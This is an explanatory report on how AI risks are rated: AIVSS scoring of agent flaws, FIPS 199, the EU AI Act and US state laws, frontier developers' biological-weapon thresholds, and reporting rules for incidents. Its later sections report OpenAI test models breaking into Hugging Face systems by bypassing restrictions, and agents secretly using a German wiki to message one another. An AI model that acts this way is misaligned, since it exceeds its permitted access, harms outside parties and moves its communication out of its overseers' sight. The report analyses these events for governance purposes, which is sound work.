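The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, starts from a CVSS score and adds points for what an AI agent can do. The project released the current version, 0.8, on March 19, 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

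OWASP lists ten factors that can make a flaw worse:

- whether the agent acts without human approval
- the power of the tools it can use
- how far ordinary language controls its actions
- how much information about its surroundings it uses
- how unpredictable its behaviour is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps a memory between sessions
- whether it can change identity or permissions
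- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself.

An assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The calculation then has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

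OWASP does not allow version 3.1 scores as inputs, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores can go into the formula. In a hypothetical example, a leak has a version 4.0 score of 8.0, and a working demonstration of the attack exists. One company's assistant mostly answers questions and has a factor total of 3. Another company's agent can send emails and run code without approval, and has a factor total of 8.

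| Protections | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing | 8.6, high | 9.6, critical |
| Partial | 7.1, high | 7.9, high |
| Strong | 5.7, medium | 6.4, medium |

For the agent with weak protections, the uplift is 2 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.552, which raises the score to 9.552, or 9.6 after rounding. The difference between the two products is reasonable because a leak can do more damage if an agent can also act on the stolen information.

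In this example, strong protections lower the agent's score by 3.2 points, about twice as much as its abilities raised it. When the assessor judges the protections to be strong, the maximum possible score falls from 10 to 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so no flaw can rate above medium, even if attackers are already exploiting it. OWASP says assessors should have evidence that the protections work, and calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional until organisations report more data.

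Without that reduction, the system tends to produce high scores. OWASP applied it to ten example flaws, all with weak or missing protections. CVSS rated three of them critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rated seven critical and three high. The largest change, from 2.1 to 7.1, was for an attack that gradually alters an assistant's goals. High scores may draw attention to overlooked dangers, but they are less useful for deciding what to fix first if nearly every flaw gets one. OWASP also warns users not to average the scores or read much into small differences between them.

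### FIPS 199 and the highest of three ratings

Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), which NIST issued in 2004, rates information and the systems that hold it, whether or not they have a known flaw. US federal agencies must use it for most of their systems. An agency separately rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low ("limited"), moderate ("serious") or high ("severe or catastrophic").

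If a system holds several kinds of information, the agency takes the highest rating for each of the three properties. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of those three as the level for the whole system. Suppose two agencies use the same assistant:

| Property | Assistant with access to witness protection files | Assistant with access to published weather reports |
|---|---|---|
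| Confidentiality | High | Low |
| Integrity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Availability | Low | Low |
| Overall level | High | Moderate |

A leak would be far worse at the first agency, but a flaw in the assistant would have the same CVSS base score at both. CVSS lets users adjust the score for their own circumstances. Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak would fall to 7.6 if the second agency rated its need for confidentiality as low, and rise to 10 if the first agency rated its need as high.

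Taking the highest rating also prevents a low rating for one property from hiding a high rating for another. However, it gives a system with one high rating the same overall level as a system with three, whereas CVSS would normally score a flaw higher if it also let an attacker alter data or shut down the service.

### Why a critical flaw may have no class in AI law

The EU AI Act would normally put a general office assistant in its transparency tier, and a security flaw would not change that. The Act does, however, require high-risk systems to be resistant to attack.

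The Act's definition of a serious incident is a closer fit because it covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, including the right to protection of personal data. A large theft of private emails could qualify. EchoLeak probably does not, since nobody is known to have used it to steal data and the definition excludes near misses. The Act might not require even an actual theft to be reported if the assistant was not a high-risk system, although EU data protection law has its own rules on reporting breaches.

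California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois are less likely to cover this kind of failure. They can cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and stolen emails are not weights. A leak could in theory cause more than $1 billion in losses, but to meet the general threshold, the model must also have done something specific, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

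These laws and CVSS use severe-sounding labels for different things. A critical CVSS score means roughly that an attack would be easy and could badly compromise a system. The score doesn't reflect how many people the data concerns or what would happen to them, so a flaw that exposes one company's lunch menus and a flaw that exposes the medical records of millions could both be rated critical. The AI laws base their labels on how a system is used or on harm to people and property, and most flaws that companies fix in time cause no such harm.

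Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with software flaws directly. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of products that the law covers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5 can therefore require a report even when one with a score of 9.3 does not. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems* that these reporting duties were not aimed at the danger of AI agents having too much power.

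## A model that could help make a biological weapon

A security score rates a flaw in software that people already use. The companies that train the most powerful AI models also rate the more remote danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model is a hazard even though it has not malfunctioned or harmed anyone, and its rating depends on what it could enable.

The developers write the policies behind these ratings themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

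### From test results to safeguards

A developer cannot test this danger directly, because that would mean making a weapon. It starts with a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack and how an AI model could help. It then gives the model tasks that stand in for parts of the attacker's work, and may ask outside experts to look for abilities the tests missed.

These tests are better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that a strong result does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. A reassuring result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people may later get more out of it by using it differently or connecting it to other tools.

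The developer next judges how much the model adds to what people could do without it, which researchers often call "uplift". The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial of novices attempting a harmless laboratory exercise, 10% succeed with the tools of 2021, 30% with last year's best AI model, and 35% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with last year's model. A developer that always used the latest rival model as its baseline could report a small uplift every year while the total uplift since 2021 became large.

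The three leading developers avoid this by fixing the baseline, at least for some thresholds. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so any help those models could already give does not count. A practical drawback of fixed baselines is that it gets harder each year to find out what people could do with older tools.

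The rating is a judgment based on this evidence, not the result of a formula. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer applies the safeguards required at that threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Good safeguards can make a model fit for release without lowering its capability rating.

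### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each have two thresholds that cover biological weapons.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Tracked: the model's help creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |
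| Upper threshold | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself with suitable equipment | Novel weapons: the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | No generative AI |
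| Response at the lower threshold | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release | Filters on harmful requests, access controls and security for the model's weights | Safeguards, and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Response at the upper threshold | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Protections at least as strong, across more uses, and advice to policymakers | The same process, plus a documented argument that the model is safe to release |

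OpenAI's High threshold is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, since both concern people with only basic training. The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's concerns whether the model could enable an expert.

Google DeepMind defines its levels by the harm that could follow, so its staff have to estimate consequences as well as abilities. "Expected harm" also depends on likelihood, so the critical level is closer to a rating of risk than of capability alone.

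The responses differ in how firmly they bind the company. OpenAI's policy requires a halt at the Critical level, though its handling of a Critical rating for cybersecurity has been disputed. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

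The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* has three risk levels. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk, in which case Meta stops development. A model is at the high level if it gives significant help without enabling the whole attack, and Meta does not release it until it has reduced the risk. Meta can release models at the moderate level.

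xAI's August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* set a pass mark for release instead of tiers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it should refuse. This rate is easier to measure than uplift, but it tests the safeguards more than the underlying ability. A model with dangerous knowledge could pass by refusing reliably. The limit also counts a trivial answer the same as one that removes an attacker's main obstacle.

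### How the policies have changed

Anthropic has made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. It now promises regular reports on its models' risks and publishes safety goals that it does not consider hard commitments.

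*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Anthropic has also changed its upper biological threshold. In 2025 the threshold was whether a model could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, released in July, mainly changed the rules on automated research and risk reports and did not change the biological thresholds.

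Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026 to catch "potential less extreme risks sooner", according to the company post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026). The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

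OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on particular risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. In August 2026, it announced another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) because it wanted safeguards to cover training as well as release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching critical levels that had been mostly hypothetical for OpenAI in 2023.

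### How developers have rated their models

Developers publish their ratings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Some of the first models to trigger the biological safeguards did so as a precaution:

| Model | Biological rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Treated as needing the safeguards for known weapons | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
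| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Treated as High | OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" but chose to be cautious |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google, August 2025) | At the alert threshold, below the critical level | The model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to require closer assessment |

The wording in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* shows that a severity rating can depend on the burden of proof. If OpenAI had required positive evidence before applying the High rating, the same test results could have put the product in a lower class. The company now describes its approach as a general practice, and says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

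In July 2026, Google still considered its models below its critical level. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model reaching that level without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Google's rating is weak evidence that its models were less capable than its rivals', because the companies use different thresholds and may require different amounts of proof.

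Each rating also applies to only one category. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level in any category (OpenAI, 2026). That rating does not mean that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for biology, or that it helps attackers more readily than older models do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower cybersecurity rating.

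### OpenAI's two severity floors

OpenAI uses two definitions of the harms it most wants to prevent. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the Frontier Governance Framework, systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the first framework's threshold is at least 40 times as high for deaths and at least 200 times as high for financial damage.

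OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

The lower minimum death toll barely changes how models are classified for biological risk. Of the Governance Framework's three tiers, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 does the same with the Critical threshold. A model that reaches High therefore also reaches Tier 2, even though one document covers harms with thousands of casualties and the other starts at 51 deaths.

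The floor matters more when OpenAI decides which dangers to track at all. Under the Preparedness Framework, a danger must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the model to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would reach the severe level.
- The harm is new, in that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
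- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Biological weapons fit all five. A chatbot that encourages suicide probably would not fit them all, even if the deaths eventually reached thousands, because the harm would build up over many separate conversations and the developer could correct the chatbot in the meantime.

A change in the minimum severity a framework covers can remove a risk from it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework partly because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this decision "entirely unpersuasive". The Governance Framework includes a similar danger, "harmful manipulation", as one of its four categories, although OpenAI is still exploring how to assess it.

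### Catastrophic risk in California and risk tiers in the EU

The figures in OpenAI's lower floor match those in California's SB 53, except that the law counts serious injuries together with deaths. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

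- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law sets its own baseline by excluding information that people can get in substantially similar form from public sources other than AI models.

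California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed its threshold. The attack would not exceed the figure in OpenAI's document, which covers only deaths, but OpenAI could still include it because its definition is not limited to that figure.

In its own policy, Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 separately, in its compliance documents. Both companies' approaches are consistent with the law, which lets developers choose their own capability thresholds.

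The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, but sets no numerical minimum for these risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

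The Code has each signatory define its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. OpenAI meets this requirement with its Tiers 1 to 3. Each signatory also decides and explains which levels of risk it will accept. Two developers can therefore both follow the Code and put the same ability in different tiers.

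Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

### Which models the laws cover

Both sets of laws identify the most powerful models by how much computation their training took. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois is ten times as high, at 10^26.

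A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk. The model used only about a third of the computation required for the three states to treat it as a frontier model, so they would not treat it as one even if tests showed that it could give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

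The EU's threshold is less rigid because a developer can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal computing threshold. Computation is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before testing begins, but better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.

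### An attack that kills 300 people

Suppose an attacker uses expert-level help from a frontier model to release a biological weapon. The attack kills 300 people, seriously injures nobody else and causes $500 million in damage. The schemes would treat an outcome of this size differently:

| Scheme | Severity floor or nearest equivalent | Would 300 deaths be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
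| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| xAI's 2025 policy | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
| Anthropic's threshold for known weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Unclear |
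| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse | No |
| Google DeepMind's critical level | Harm at "severe scale" | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Set by each developer | Depends on the developer |

COVID-19 has caused more than seven million confirmed deaths, so Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is far above this example. After the attack, one death would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

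The "no" for the Preparedness Framework applies to the outcome, not necessarily to the model. If the model had enabled a novice to create a known biological threat, it would meet the description of the High threshold whether the attack killed 300 people or nobody. A weapon that could have killed thousands may kill far fewer because the attacker makes a mistake or doctors respond quickly.

### The case for a high floor and the objections

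OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It has other safety measures for smaller harms. A high threshold also limits the use of disruptive measures, such as halting development or blocking many questions about biology. These measures have drawbacks, including for vaccine researchers, and a lower threshold could require them for abilities that many ordinary tools share.

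Another argument is that people can learn from smaller failures and correct them, while a developer may be able to do little once a pandemic has started. This helps explain why OpenAI considers whether a harm can be remedied as well as how large it is. Whether a catastrophe deserves extra weight beyond the number of its victims is a separate moral question.

But an attack that killed 300 people would be among the deadliest terrorist attacks of recent decades, and a policy written only for larger events might give a developer little reason to prepare for it. Developers would also find it very hard to predict from tests of a model whether an attack would kill 300 people or 3,000, because the attacker's choices and the public health response can affect the number of victims as much as the model's help does. If developers cannot reliably tell the two cases apart in advance, a floor between them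 gives a false impression of precision.

Google DeepMind's tracked level partly addresses the first objection by extending the company's policy to smaller attacks, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. It does less to address the second, because staff still have to predict whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". Neither level's definition includes a number of deaths, so two assessors could agree that a model might contribute to an attack with 300 victims and still put the model at different levels.

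## Test models that broke into another company's systems

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in injured nobody, and the known damage was small. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that many people called it a "warning shot" and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

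This event will rate low under a scheme that counts damage, but it could reach the top level under one based on what the models were able to do. Some laws may not cover the event because they apply only to models on the market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved.

### The four kinds of serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting such incidents, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, in September 2025, and this still appears to be the latest version. It covers high-risk systems, so it is only an indirect guide to how the definition applies to a general-purpose model.

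| Harm in Article 3(49) | How the draft interprets it | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, and psychological illness that impairs daily life | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, people must rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot restore essential records | Very unlikely |
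| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only if it significantly interferes with rights on a large scale | Possibly, if the models accessed enough personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property can no longer serve its purpose; the cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price | Doubtful |

The Act does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, so under a literal reading even a minor breach of data protection rules might qualify as a serious incident. The draft requires infringements to be large-scale because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, so discrimination like that alleged against Workday could be a serious incident even if nobody is physically injured.

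The draft interprets "indirectly" broadly. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. But the draft only counts harm that occurs when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. That limit is hard to apply to an internal test because no customer is using a product.

### Three sets of reporting rules

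Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it can, and within two, ten or 15 days of becoming aware of it. The two-day limit also covers a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

A provider can send an incomplete report first. Under the draft, a company that cannot tell within two days whether damage to a power network is irreversible should report it anyway. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements, because the device rules already cover deaths and injuries. A death after a missed sepsis case would therefore normally be reported under the device rules.

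The models that broke into Hugging Face were general-purpose models, so the separate duty in Article 55 is more relevant. It requires reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The break-in seems to fit the five-day category. But Article 3(49) of the AI Act does not list cybersecurity breaches as a kind of harm, so a breach could have a deadline under the Code without clearly meeting the Act's definition of a serious incident.

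### Whether EU law required a report

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the event probably falls outside the reporting duty. Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, reasons as follows:

1. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market or in service.
2. OpenAI had not released the model, and the evaluation was internal.
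3. The duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market.
4. OpenAI therefore had no clear channel for reporting the event to the AI Office.

Küsters considers this a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation avoids a similar gap because independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and commercial flights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also suggests that the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

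By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this event was reportable under the Act, although future incidents may not be. They also note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the event.

A case for a duty to report has to answer Küsters's objections and then show a harm that the Act recognises. One possible version has three steps:

1. The event also involved a model on the market. OpenAI attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model, and Sol was available to the public by July 25.
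2. The exclusion for testing no longer applied once the models were acting on another company's live systems.
3. The break-in led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49), most plausibly an infringement of data protection rules or serious harm to property.

The first step depends on whether Sol was already on the EU market when the break-in happened. If it was, Küsters's argument is much weaker for Sol than for the unreleased model. A future break-in involving only unreleased models would not pass this step.

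The third step is the hardest to establish from the public evidence. Even if Article 55 covered both models, OpenAI would have to report the event only if it was a serious incident, and the models are known to have accessed only limited private data. OpenAI told the AI Office about the event, but that does not settle the legal question, because a company can report an event without being required to.

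### The critical safety incident in state law

California, New York and Illinois share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident, but only California's law was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of the parts require actual harm and do not apply.

| Part of the definition | Does the break-in fit? |
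|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the harm is far below the threshold |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was injured |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear |

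The fourth part has three further elements, and an event must meet all of them:

- **Deception.** The models bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them. But they may simply have used every available means to complete their task, and it was not publicly known when Arnold and Llerena wrote whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to produce the behaviour.** The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This element is arguably met.
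- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to show. The models displayed a dangerous ability, but a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from an event that kills more than 50 people.

Under this definition, a developer has to report only if the model deceived it, but a state may need a report to find out whether that happened. Arnold and Llerena object that the threshold is very high when a report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

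They would make reporting depend on how much an event could change what governments know about AI risks. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures, even if nobody was harmed. Most of these reports could have relaxed deadlines, and legislators could keep the narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

### The OECD's levels

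The OECD's definitions leave less doubt about whether the event has a class, because they cover potential harm as well as actual harm.

| Level | What it requires | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Yes |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | Arguably |
| AI incident | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably |
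| Serious AI incident | Death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption, a serious violation of rights, or other serious harm | Probably not |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | No |

The break-in could reasonably have two ratings, one as an incident for the damage it did and another as a serious hazard for what similar models might do elsewhere, because a single label would cover only one of these.

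The OECD also runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news reports. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, is labelled an "AI incident". The machine-written explanation is that compromising Hugging Face's infrastructure "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". According to a disclaimer, the monitor's information does not represent the OECD's official views.

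The monitor's label is plausible, but its reason is weak. EU law, for example, defines critical infrastructure as something, such as a power network, that is necessary for an essential service. A website for sharing AI models probably does not qualify. The monitor could have reached the same label by treating the break-in as harm to property. The reason would matter more under the AI Act, because an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure must be reported sooner than one that damages other property.

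### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates the model rather than the event. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

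OpenAI applies its rules for the Critical level, including the halt to development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An unreleased model can therefore be Critical even if it falls outside Article 55.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several AI policy specialists thought the break-in met this description. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" leaves room for dispute. The phrase might require a model to exploit a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

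That ambiguity affects only the first way of reaching the level. A single break-in would also be weak evidence that a model can attack "many" critical systems. The break-in fits the second way better because that way has neither requirement, although people could still disagree about whether the attack was new enough and whether Hugging Face was well enough defended.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI had promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. It later said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High, but did not make clear whether "previous models" included the unreleased model involved in the break-in. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model that was not involved.

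Critics also questioned whether OpenAI had followed its rules for the High level. In February 2026 they alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it.

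A Critical rating could also affect legal duties. The highest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definition of Critical. If the unreleased model had reached that tier, it would be harder to deny that the break-in demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk.

### The German wiki

A second incident caused even less visible harm. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026 and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, calling it a case of misalignment.

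On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but it did not say when it had received the report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the event with Article 3(49) and finds no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental rights obligations or serious damage to property.

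OpenAI had reasons to report anyway, because reporting a doubtful case is safer for a company than not reporting it. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, a company that offers a general-purpose model has also risked a fine from the Commission, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The classification also determines whether the report was late. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. OpenAI could have missed a deadline only if the event was a serious incident, and even then it would depend on when the company filed. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki as a research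 finding, which helps explain why it disclosed the break-in much sooner.

### How other rules treat near misses

The break-in caused some harm, so it was not purely a near miss. But much of the concern about it, and nearly all of the concern about the wiki, is about what similar models could do next time. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out that potential harm, while other EU laws include it:

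- The medical device rules define a serious incident as one that led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious decline in health.
- The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, requires reports of incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption.

A faulty hospital device can be reportable before it injures anyone, whereas a fault in a general-purpose model normally becomes reportable only after it causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is closer to the device rules, defining incidents broadly as events that "did or could have caused harm".

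The argument for including near misses is that a developer can fix a fault before it causes serious harm, and other companies can learn from it. The main drawback is the number of reports. Unexpected behaviour is common in AI tests, and an authority that received a report of every failure could overlook the important ones. The Commission's draft uses a similar argument to limit which rights infringements count.

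The Code of Practice partly combines the two approaches. It requires reports only of serious incidents, but Hennis notes that three of its other measures cover near misses. Developers must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. If near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must also reassess its safety framework and update its report on the model. Developers must therefore take near misses into account without having to report each one by a deadline, but they also decide which events count as near misses.

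### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary process for reporting unexpected or concerning behaviour by the company's models. The process does not require proof of harm. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

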